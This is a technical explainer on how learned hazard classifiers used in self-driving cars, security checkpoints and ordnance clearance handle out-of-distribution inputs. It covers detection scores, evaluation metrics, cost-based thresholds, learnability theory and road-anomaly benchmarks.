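# How learned hazard classifiers behave on unfamiliar inputs, and how they are validated

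## Hazard classifiers and inputs unlike their training data

A hazard classifier is a computer model trained on labelled examples to classify an object or scene as dangerous or harmless, or to score how dangerous it is. Self-driving cars use such models, as do airport and school checkpoints, hospitals that screen scans for disease, and crews looking for unexploded shells among scrap metal on former firing ranges. A hazard here is anything that could cause physical harm in the given situation.

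Developers usually measure a classifier's accuracy on examples that resemble its training data. In use, the classifier also receives kinds of objects that were not in the training set, and familiar objects in new weather, through new sensors or at new sites. It labels these inputs too. Researchers call them out-of-distribution (OOD) because they come from a different statistical distribution than the training data, and call inputs from the same distribution in-distribution.

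### From signal to action

*Detecting and Classifying UXO* (Beran, Zelt and Billings, 2013) describes how a survey crew decides whether to dig for buried unexploded ordnance (UXO), such as a 37-millimetre artillery projectile on a former range. The crew first maps the site with an electromagnetic sensor and marks every spot where the signal exceeds a set amplitude, usually the weakest signal it expects from the smallest munition at the site. It then returns to each marked spot with a better instrument, whose coils produce a changing magnetic field that induces electric currents in the buried metal. When the field switches off, the currents die away, and receivers on the surface record the weakening magnetic field from those currents.

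Signal strength alone is a poor guide, because a deep shell can produce as weak a signal as a shallow scrap of metal. Software therefore fits a physical model to the recording and separates the object's location and orientation from its polarizabilities, three curves that describe how strongly the object responds along each of its axes and how fast the response decays. These curves are the features used for classification. The software compares them with reference curves for known munitions and ranks every buried item by how closely it matches. An analyst chooses a "stop dig point" on the list, and the crew digs up everything above it and leaves the rest. If the data for an item are too poor to classify it, the crew measures again or digs as a precaution. This is called abstention, which means declining to classify a case and passing it to a person or a cautious default action.

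In this chain people chose the features. In a neural network that reads camera or X-ray images, training produces them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe the usual structure. Most of the network turns the image into a list of numbers, the features, and a final layer turns the features into one raw score per class, the logits. The softmax function then converts the logits z into shares that add up to one:

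p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With two classes, "weapon" and "harmless", and logits of 2 and 0, softmax assigns 0.88 to the weapon class and 0.12 to the harmless class. These shares always sum to 1 across the listed classes, so no share is left for an object that belongs to none of them. Many systems therefore compute a second score for how unfamiliar the input is. This score may be the largest softmax share, with a low value suggesting unfamiliarity, or the distance between the input's features and those of the training examples. Its threshold is separate from the threshold for danger.

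What happens after the threshold is applied depends on the setting. At a checkpoint, an officer opens the flagged bag. In a car, the label goes to planning software, which predicts what could happen next and picks a course of action for the controllers to carry out. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, divide this process into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. The classifier is part of the "understand" stage, and its errors pass into the "decide" and "act" stages.

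### What makes something a hazard

Somebody has to attach the hazard labels to the training data, and the rule they use largely determines what happens with a new object.

The most common rule for identifying hazards is a list of categories, such as pistol, knife, pedestrian and mortar shell. It provides no way to judge an object that isn't on the list. *Vision and Language* (2026) describes COOOL, a driving benchmark that focuses on hazards such lists omit, including animals, debris, smoke and distant obstacles. Many of these hazards cover less than 50 by 50 pixels when a driver begins to react.

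A second rule classifies items by their physical properties. At Pole Mountain, a site in Wyoming, Beran and colleagues plotted each buried item by its size and the decay of its electromagnetic response. The munitions clustered among the large items with slowly decaying responses, and the scrap among the small items with fast-decaying ones. Shape also helps, because most munitions have a circular cross-section, which makes two of the three polarizability curves nearly equal. A munition missing from the reference library could still fall in the right region of such a plot. A length of thick steel pipe presumably could too, since the properties describe a solid round piece of metal, not whether it contains explosive.

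The label can also depend on where the object is and how the car is moving. *Detecting What Matters* (Taha, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines a danger zone in front of a car. The zone turns with the steering angle, and its depth is a minimum safe distance plus the distance the car travels in two seconds at its current speed. Any object counts as harmful if enough of its base overlaps the zone. The detector receives a camera image, laser measurements, the speed and the steering angle, but not the zone's borders, so it has to learn the rule from the labels during training.

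One of Taha and colleagues' motivating cases is a heavy metal object in the lane that a conventional detector mistakes for a piece of trash. The danger-zone rule makes that mistake irrelevant, but it classifies an empty plastic bag in the lane as harmful and a child on the kerb who is about to run into the road as harmless. Taha and colleagues present the rule as a simplified proof of concept and accept that the nature of an object also affects the harm it can do.

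### How an input can differ from the training data

The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines data as in-distribution when the joint distribution P(X, Y) is the same in training and in use, where X is the input and Y is its correct label. A car comes close to meeting this condition when it drives on streets and in weather that its training footage covered well, as does a baggage scanner at the checkpoint that supplied its training images.

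Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class absent from the training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a car whose detector was not trained to recognize bicycles. An example at a checkpoint would be an explosive device shown to a classifier trained to recognize only guns and knives.

In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different. The distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X), does not. The standard driving example is a model trained on daytime images and used at night. In medical screening, the cause is often a different hospital. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists imaging view, image quality, acquisition protocol and patient group among the things that can change without changing the diagnosis.

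Whether an unfamiliar input is a new class or a new appearance of an old one depends partly on how finely the developer divided the classes. A 3D-printed plastic pistol is a new class if the training list names types of firearm, but a new appearance of an old class if the list has a single "gun" class.

Another kind of shift is a change in the base rate, which is how often real hazards occur among everything the system examines. P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays fixed, so hazards become more or less common but look the same. For example, children on a given street step into the road more often when school lets out. In medicine, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often train on a more even mix of ill and healthy patients than a clinic will see.

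Authors use these names differently, which causes confusion. Flores and colleagues call a change of base rate "label shift". Hodge and colleagues use "label shift" for the arrival of a new class. They classify it as a semantic shift, along with "concept shift", where the labelling rule changes, as when an airport bans an item it used to allow.

Some errors do not come from a shift. Hodge and colleagues start from the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which a developer claims that the system is safe, and give the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain. A rare European sign with only a few training images lies inside it, but in a part that the data hardly cover. Training may also have failed on a sign that the data did cover. This last failure is an ordinary error on a familiar input, so it can occur even when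 the unfamiliarity score is low.

### Unfamiliar and dangerous

Familiarity is a relation between an input and a training set. Danger is a relation between an object and the people around it. The two vary independently, which gives four combinations:

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A pedestrian in the lane; a common pistol in a bag. *Flag.* | A parked car beside the road; a laptop in a bag. *Pass.* |
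| **Unfamiliar** | A fallen machine part in the lane; a weapon of a new kind. *Flag.* | A scrap of foil drifting across the lane; an odd musical instrument in a bag. *Pass.* |

The two cells in the bottom row require opposite responses, yet a perfect detector of unfamiliarity would give both the same high score. If the system treats everything unfamiliar as a hazard, the car brakes hard for foil. If it ignores unfamiliarity and relies on the nearest known class, it may drive into the machine part. Abstention helps where a person has time to look, as at a checkpoint. But in a moving car, even the cautious default is an action, and sudden braking can cause a collision.

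Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard or Anomaly?*, built a set of 610 images around a closely related grid. Following the US workplace-safety agency OSHA, they define a hazard as a source of potential physical harm under normal interaction. An anomaly is something unexpected in a scene, such as an object in the wrong place, whether or not it is dangerous. A first responder who mistakes a red costume for blood has reported an anomaly as a hazard. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, often make the same mistake. The annotators disagreed on some borderline images and left out those they still couldn't agree on after discussion.

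An anomaly need not be out-of-distribution. A pistol in hand luggage is unexpected, but it is in-distribution for a classifier trained on thousands of pistols. Li and colleagues make the same distinction in statistical terms, noting that an outlier can come from a low-density region of the training distribution without any distribution shift.

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 also uses a grid. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard sorts driving scenarios into known or unknown and hazardous or not hazardous, and is meant to shrink the set that is both unknown and hazardous. "Hazard" has a slightly different meaning here. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the standard ties a hazard to dangerous behaviour of the vehicle, so the fallen machine part becomes part of a hazardous scenario only through how the car responds to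 it.

### Error rates and summary scores

At a given threshold, a classifier has a miss rate, which is the share of real hazards it labels harmless, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless objects it labels hazards. A lower threshold reduces misses and adds false alarms. Several other measures are meant to describe a classifier across thresholds. To illustrate them, suppose that two hazards get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and four harmless objects get 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

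- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance gives 0.5. Here the hazard outscores the harmless object in 7 of the 8 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.
- **FPR95** is the false-alarm rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the targets. Catching both hazards takes a threshold of 0.4, which also flags one of the four harmless objects: 25%.
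- **Average precision** goes down the ranked list and, at each hazard, notes what share of the objects so far were hazards. That share is 1 at the first hazard and 2/3 at the second, for an average of 0.83.

If there are ten copies of each harmless object, AUROC and FPR95 do not change, because both use rates calculated separately for hazards and harmless objects. Average precision falls to 0.58, because ten harmless objects now rank between the two hazards. A classifier can therefore have a high AUROC even when nearly all its alerts are false.

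Studies of unfamiliar inputs often count unfamiliar objects as the "positive" cases, whether or not they are dangerous. An AUROC of 0.95 for detecting unfamiliar objects does not measure how well the same system separates dangerous objects from harmless ones.

A classifier is calibrated if, among all objects to which it assigns a 10% probability of being a hazard, 10% are hazards, and likewise for every other probability. A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and observed frequency over groups of similar scores. AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves it unchanged. A perfectly calibrated classifier can still be useless for telling cases apart. Flores and colleagues give the example of a forecast that assigns the overall base rate to every case.

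Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, asked which measures rank models by their value for yes-or-no decisions. They proved that expected calibration error does not do this, whatever one assumes about the harm done by misses and false alarms. Accuracy does so only if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, which is seldom true of hazards.

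### Costs, rarity and the threshold

If the costs are known, they fix the threshold. Let p be the probability that an object is a hazard, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the object then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, and passing it has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

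*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule in a general form and notes that a cost can be lost time or the severity of an illness as well as money. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) compares missing a bomb bound for a flight with searching an innocent passenger. If the miss is a thousand times worse, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so security staff should search a bag that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

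Human review adds a third choice, and *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives the two thresholds that result. Let C_man be the cost of a review. Under the generous assumption that review never errs, the system should pass an object without review when p is below C_man/C_miss, flag it without review when p is above 1 − C_man/C_FA, and send it to a person otherwise. With costs of 1 for a review, 10 for a false alarm and 1,000 for a miss, objects with p between 0.1% and 90% go to review. This range narrows as C_man rises and eventually disappears.

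When hazards are rare, even a classifier with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms. If one object in 100,000 is a hazard, ten million objects contain 100 hazards. A checkpoint classifier with a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would catch 95 of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 0.9% of its alerts would be real. At Pole Mountain, where 160 of the 2,370 items that crews dug up counted as munitions, the same error rates would make about 99% of alerts real.

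Although only 0.9% of the checkpoint classifier's alerts are true, by the cost rule acting on them is still worthwhile on average if a miss is more than about 105 times as bad as a false alarm. But staff will see around a hundred false alerts for each true one, which will probably make them less attentive.

A classifier's reported probabilities need adjusting when hazards are more or less common than in the training set. Elkan gives the correction, as do Flores and colleagues. It is easiest to calculate with odds. The corrected odds equal the reported odds multiplied by the odds of a hazard in the new setting, divided by the odds of a hazard in the training set. For example, if half the training images showed weapons and the classifier reports a 99% probability that a bag contains one, the corrected probability is about 0.1% in a setting where one bag in 100,000 contains a weapon.

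This correction holds only if hazards and harmless objects each look as they did in training. A new kind of weapon or a new scanner breaks that condition. The cost rule has the same weakness because it needs a correct probability for the object being classified, and no observed frequency supports the probability assigned to an object unlike anything in the training data.

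## Theoretical limits on recognising unfamiliar inputs

Developers usually have to build an unfamiliarity score from familiar data alone, because nobody can list everything a car or baggage scanner will encounter. Both proofs and experiments show limits on what such a score can detect, and the severity of those limits depends on how the unfamiliar inputs differ from the familiar ones.

### Four scores for unfamiliarity

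Four scores recur in this research, and all of them work with a classifier that somebody has already trained. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of the softmax shares p_k:

MSP(x) = max_k p_k

This score measures how strongly the network favours one listed class over the others. Li and colleagues note that it still performs about as well as the best newer scores on recent benchmarks.

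Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score instead. For logits z, its basic form is

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

and a high value suggests unfamiliarity. Energy depends on how large the logits are, while MSP depends only on the differences between them. Logits of 2 and 0 give an MSP of 0.88, and so do logits of 10 and 8, but the energies are −2.1 and −10.1. Liu and colleagues give a real case with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One of those photographs and a picture of a house number had nearly the same MSP, 1.0 and 0.99, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

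They then tested the network on six sets of unfamiliar images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images, MSP let through 51% of the unfamiliar ones on average and energy let through 33%. These rates are the FPR95 with familiar images as the targets. Measured by AUROC, the gain from using energy was much smaller, from 0.909 to 0.919, and energy did worse than MSP on photographs of textures.

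The other two scores use the features, written h(x) here, in place of the logits. The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance to the nearest class centre, adjusted for how much the features normally vary:

M(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average of the features for class c in the training data, and S is the covariance matrix of the features. A deviation of 2 from μ_c adds 1 to the score in a direction where the variance is 4, but adds 16 in a direction where the variance is 0.25. The formula assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance.

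Nearest-neighbour distance drops that assumption. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes it as the distance from the input's features to those of the k-th closest training example, x_(k):

D_k(x) = ‖h(x) − h(x_(k))‖

For both distance scores a high value suggests unfamiliarity.

### High confidence far from the data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a common type of network becomes more certain as inputs move away from its training data. Its units apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

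The whole network is a linear function plus a constant as long as no unit switches between zero and a positive output. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the logits are z = Vx + a, with a fixed matrix V and vector a. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, the gap between any two logits changes linearly with α. If the gap between two classes grows by 0.1 for each unit of α, it reaches about 10 at α = 100, and softmax gives the leading class a share of 0.99995.

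The proof requires that no two rows of V are identical, since otherwise two classes could rise together and split the probability. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Dividing the logits by a constant, a common way to soften overconfident outputs, does not help, because the gap between them still grows without limit. Energy has the same weakness, because if the leading logit keeps rising, the energy keeps falling and the input looks increasingly familiar.

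Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far an image can be scaled. Not every classifier is overconfident far from the training data, either. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, which compute their outputs from distances to the training examples, assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes once an input is far enough from every example.

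### Features that training never produces

Li and colleagues address ordinary photographs of objects that the network has no class for, such as a fallen machine part in the road, rather than images scaled towards infinity.

One argument for a theoretical limit is that a classifier is trained to separate the known classes, so training does not push it to learn features that don't help with this, even if they would distinguish a new object from everything in the training set. The new object can then have the same features as a known class, in which case no score computed from those features can tell the two apart. The same is true of scores computed from the logits, because the final layer calculates the logits from the features.

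Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of familiar images correctly. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Presumably the network had learned the features that distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks, and dogs share most of them. A baggage classifier trained on pistols and laptops might likewise classify a flat explosive device as a laptop.

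Three classes are very few, and dogs are a hard new object for a network trained on cats. To find out how much of the problem remains in larger networks, Li and colleagues used four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each network, they trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, then tested it on held-out images. Although the oracle was trained on unfamiliar images that a real detector would not have, it could not cleanly separate the familiar images from those in the harder sets, such as ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes.

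The oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC is good evidence that useful information in the features is scarce or hard to extract, but it does not prove that the information is missing. Li and colleagues go further, calling the shortfall "irreducible error" and saying that no method based on the features can remove it. However, the oracle is limited to a flat boundary through the feature space, and a detector with a curved boundary might do better.

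Detection also depends on choosing the right features. Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 combined dimensions, again using both familiar and unfamiliar images, and kept the number that gave the Mahalanobis score its best result. Its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best dimensions varied with the unfamiliar set. In one network, the 32 dimensions that helped to detect ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and wildlife photographs. Two refinements of the Mahalanobis score are designed to identify the relevant dimensions from familiar data alone, but they brought little or no improvement on vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

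### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar objects

Li and colleagues separately object that MSP, energy and other scores based on logits reflect how uncertain the network is about which listed class to choose, not whether the object belongs to any of them. The network can be uncertain which class to choose for an object that does belong to one, or confidently choose a class for an object that belongs to none.

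Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct. The networks were much less certain about these photographs than about other familiar ones, and scores based on logits distinguished these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A checkpoint system could similarly mistake an X-ray image of a pistol lying across a laptop for an unfamiliar input.

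An unfamiliar object can also get a confident label. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence it had for real trucks. On photographs of striped textures, every logit score that Li and colleagues tried on ImageNet networks did about as well as guessing. Across 14 ImageNet networks and three unfamiliar sets, a threshold on maximum softmax probability (MSP) that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

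Combining these two kinds of score would help if they failed on different objects. It did help some networks on textures, but on ImageNet-OOD and the wildlife photographs the combined score had no clear advantage over either score alone. Li and colleagues extend the objection to ensembles, which compare the outputs of several networks. They argue that with more training data from the familiar classes, the networks come to agree, including on objects that belong to none of those classes.

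### Why likelihood is not enough

A generative model learns the distribution of the familiar inputs and can estimate p(x), the probability density of an input x under that distribution. One could flag every input whose density is low. This might seem to avoid the problem of missing features, because the model has to account for the whole input, not only the features that separate one class from another.

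The difficulty is that low density under the familiar distribution does not make an unfamiliar source more likely. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is out-of-distribution are

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [ p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID) ] × [ P(OOD) / P(ID) ]

where ID stands for in-distribution. A generative model trained on familiar data estimates only p(x | ID). An input can be rare among familiar objects and rarer still among unfamiliar ones.

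Li and colleagues illustrate the conflict with familiar data from a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar data from one centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. A model correctly centred on 0 flags values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A model whose centre is moved towards minus infinity describes the familiar data very badly, but it ranks every larger value as more unfamiliar. That is the best possible ranking here, and it raises the AUROC to 0.92.

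Density also depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose a scanner reports thickness on a scale from 0 to 1 and all values are equally common, so the density is the same everywhere. If the software stores the square of the thickness instead, the density is highest near zero. Thin objects now look the most familiar, although the objects have not changed. A change of scale does not affect the ratio in Bayes' rule, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

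Fine-grained categories also cause problems. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. A model that captures the frequency of every breed would treat a typical dog as 100 times more unfamiliar than a typical cat, which is useless to someone who wants to detect other animals.

Some researchers replace density with typicality, meaning whether an input lies in a region that holds most of the probability. In a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution, density peaks at the centre, yet hardly any samples fall near it. Someone still has to choose which property to test, because the centre would fail a test based on distance from the centre but pass one based on the average of its coordinates.

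Experiments support this reasoning. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussian distributions to the features of an ImageNet network and found that detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily as they deliberately made the fit worse. They also trained generative models of various sizes on photographs of celebrities. Models that assigned higher likelihood to faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. A diffusion model, a type widely used to generate pictures, detected textures very poorly after training on ImageNet but detected wildlife reasonably well. When Li and colleagues added noise to texture images, the model often reconstructed them accurately, although it had not trained on them.

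Liu and colleagues recommend energy partly because they regard it as aligned with the density of the inputs. Ordinary classifier training does not force energy to match the density, because adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not its softmax probabilities or the training loss. Liu and colleagues argue that training does tend to lower the energy of familiar images, and their results suggest that this is often enough to be useful. Even if energy matched the density perfectly, it would still have the same problems as density.

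### What familiar data can teach a detector

The failures so far belong to particular scores. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm could do better. The algorithm receives only familiar examples. It then faces a mixture in which an unknown share α of the inputs is unfamiliar, and its error is

R_α = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out

where R_in is the error on familiar inputs and R_out the error on unfamiliar ones. Fang and colleagues call detection learnable for a family of distributions if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as training examples accumulate. It must do so at a guaranteed rate for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in the family.

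If the family includes every possible pair, no algorithm can learn detection, except in the trivial case where there is only one detector to choose from. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same input can come from either source. On a firing range, a length of steel pipe and a familiar shell may produce the same reading. Suppose that 10% of familiar objects and 20% of unfamiliar ones produce it. Accepting the reading leads to fewer errors if unfamiliar objects make up less than a third of the total, and flagging it leads to fewer if they make up more. An algorithm cannot estimate that share from the training data, which contain no unfamiliar objects.

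Fang and colleagues turn this into a condition that any learnable family must meet:

min R_α = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out

Strictly, the formula uses the lowest value that detectors can approach. A detector that accepts everything has an R_in of zero, and one that flags everything has an R_out of zero. If both detectors are available, the condition requires a detector with almost no error whatever the value of α, which is impossible when the distributions overlap. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the paper, proves similar results for AUROC, so the difficulty does not come only from having to fix a threshold.

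When familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, a perfect detector exists, but an algorithm may still be unable to find it. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps where an unfamiliar object could fall. Fang and colleagues showed that, for standard fully connected neural networks, some network design makes detection learnable across all non-overlapping pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

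Digital images meet that condition, but this helps little in practice. There are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per colour. An algorithm could satisfy the guarantee by memorising every familiar image and flagging everything else, but it would need far more images than anyone could collect.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition. They allowed the number of examples needed to vary from one distribution to another, with no common limit, and placed no restriction on the form of the detector. Detection remained impossible to guarantee for all non-overlapping pairs, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Stronger assumptions do make it possible:

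| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Guarantee from familiar examples alone |
|---|---|
| They do not overlap | None |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar inputs fill a convex region | None in two or more dimensions |
| As above, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes, but with no common limit on the examples needed |
| They do not overlap, and one of the two has a density without abrupt changes | Yes, with a common limit if the familiar region has a bounded size |
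| A gap wider than a known distance τ separates them | Yes, with a common limit if the familiar region has a bounded size |

The detector in most of these proofs accepts an input only if no pair of distributions that could have produced the training examples would make that input unfamiliar. In the last row of the table, this means accepting any input within τ of a training example, which is the same as thresholding a nearest-neighbour score with k = 1. Fang and colleagues (2024) also found that nearest-neighbour detection approaches the best possible result when there is a gap, under mild conditions on the input space and the familiar classes.

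Two things limit how useful this guarantee is to a developer. First, the training examples must cover the familiar region densely enough that a new familiar input lands within τ of one of them, and the number required can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Second, the gap must exist in the space where the detector measures distance. Photographs of dogs and cats differ in their pixels, but there was no gap between them in the features of Li and colleagues' three-class network. Fang and colleagues say that cases where unfamiliar inputs closely resemble familiar ones may not be learnable, and they leave a theory of such cases open.

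These theorems concern the worst pair in a family, so a detector without a guarantee can still work on most of the objects it encounters. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and the usual benchmarks have convenient properties. For a fixed set of familiar data, Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable exactly when a single detector can be close to the best possible both on the familiar data and on each unfamiliar distribution in the family. A developer can make this condition easier to satisfy by choosing a family with fewer unfamiliar distributions. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. For a clearance crew, it may be feasible to show that a detector recognises the kinds of scrap and munitions that could plausibly lie on one range, even though no detector could be guaranteed to work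 for every buried object.

### Training on sample outliers

Developers who have some unfamiliar examples can use them in training. In outlier exposure, the network learns its classes as usual and also learns to give equal shares to all K classes when it receives an outlier x′:

loss = average of −log p_y(x) over familiar images + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′) over outliers

The constant λ sets how much weight the outliers get. Hein and colleagues used a related method with random noise in place of real outliers. They searched near each noise image for the version that the network classified with the highest confidence, and trained on that version. This lowered the network's confidence on noise and on images from unrelated datasets.

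Liu and colleagues took their outliers from a large collection of web images, after removing images that also appear in CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 network had let through an average of 51% of unfamiliar images. Outlier exposure cut this to 8.5%, and a version that trained the network to give outliers high energy and familiar images low energy cut it to 3.3%. The outliers came from a different source than the test sets, so the network had not just memorized the test images, though such a broad collection may well contain similar ones.

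When Li and colleagues tried outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 with another set of outliers, detection improved on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. Accuracy also fell by more than 10% compared with ordinary training on familiar classes whose appearance had changed, such as images with added blur or fog. A network trained to give low confidence on unusual images may therefore also give low confidence on a pedestrian in fog.

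A simpler approach is to add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The value of sample outliers therefore depends on how well they represent the unfamiliar inputs the classifier will receive. A road authority can photograph lost cargo and fallen branches in large numbers, but examples of weapons that have not yet been designed are harder to collect.

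### Larger models and broader training data

Networks trained on more varied images can learn more features, including some that their final list of classes does not need. This weakens the premise that a classifier learns only what separates its known classes, and Li and colleagues' own results show that more varied training helps networks recognise unfamiliar images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, MSP passed 77% of ImageNet-OOD as familiar with ResNet-50, a medium-sized network trained only on ImageNet, and 56% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a much larger network pretrained on internet-scale data. With the largest raw logit as the score, the share passed as familiar was 80% for ResNet-50 and 45% for DINOv2.

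Those miss rates are still high for unfamiliar objects. Even on the largest network's features, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect, and the best of six practical scores was lower still. Li and colleagues found that the extra features needed to separate ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet emerged very slowly as models grew. Much of the remaining gap closed when they used the unfamiliar images to choose the relevant features, so the larger network's features often contained information that the score did not use.

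Pretraining also makes it harder to say what is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and saw detection of ImageNet-OOD images jump among those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection those images come from. These networks had already trained on the supposedly unfamiliar objects before developers fine-tuned them on the 1,000 familiar classes. Such exposure helps a hazard classifier, provided that the objects it later encounters were also in the larger collection. But a test on those objects cannot measure how well the network detects objects that were in neither the pretraining nor the fine-tuning data.

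## Benchmark tests with unknown objects on the road

A car needs to know where an unfamiliar object is, not only that the scene contains one. Most tests on road images therefore use semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or sky. The classes usually come from Cityscapes, a set of labelled street photographs with 19 evaluation classes, none of which fits lost cargo. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (Angus, Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) shows a photograph in which a network labelled two storage crates almost entirely as road. That error seems typical. According to *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (2024), networks often give an unknown object the label of a common class next to it, and otherwise tend to choose a class that looks similar.

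### What counts as unknown

The photograph of the crates comes from LostAndFound, a 2016 dataset. *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025) describes it as the first dataset for segmenting small obstacles on the road. Its 2,104 images show 13 street scenes with 37 types of obstacle, and its labels cover only the obstacles and the free road. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) found labelling mistakes in the dataset and objected that it counts children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes includes both. Their filtered version, LostAndFound-NoKnown, has 1,043 test images with 1,709 obstacles of seven types.

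Fishyscapes has three parts. The first contains Cityscapes scenes with animals and household items pasted in from other photographs. The second uses pasted objects collected automatically from the internet, and the third contains real LostAndFound images with new labels. The review *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) leaves Fishyscapes out. Many detectors also train on pasted objects, so they may learn to recognise the pasting.

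SegmentMeIfYouCan, the benchmark by Chan and colleagues, has two tracks that differ in what must be detected. In RoadAnomaly21, an anomaly is any object that fits none of the Cityscapes classes, wherever it appears in the image. The 100 test images come from the web and show 26 types of object, including animals and unusual vehicles. In RoadObstacle21, an obstacle is anything on the road that a car should not drive over, whatever its class. The 327 test images show 31 types of obstacle, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, and some were taken in snow or at night. Chan and colleagues added this track partly because class boundaries are unclear, for example between a car, a van and a rickshaw.

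*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tree that has fallen across the road. The tree is an obstacle but not a semantic anomaly, because it belongs to a known class, vegetation, and is only in the wrong place. A perfect detector for the first track could therefore ignore it.

Both tracks treat touching objects as a single region. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) relabelled the images, and those from the third part of Fishyscapes, so that every object has its own outline. Flocks of sheep were split into dozens of separately labelled animals, and the number of labelled regions in RoadAnomaly21 rose from 262 to 739. OoDIS also includes 85 obstacle images taken at night or in extreme weather, which Chan and colleagues had left out of their experiments because the scenes differed too much from Cityscapes.

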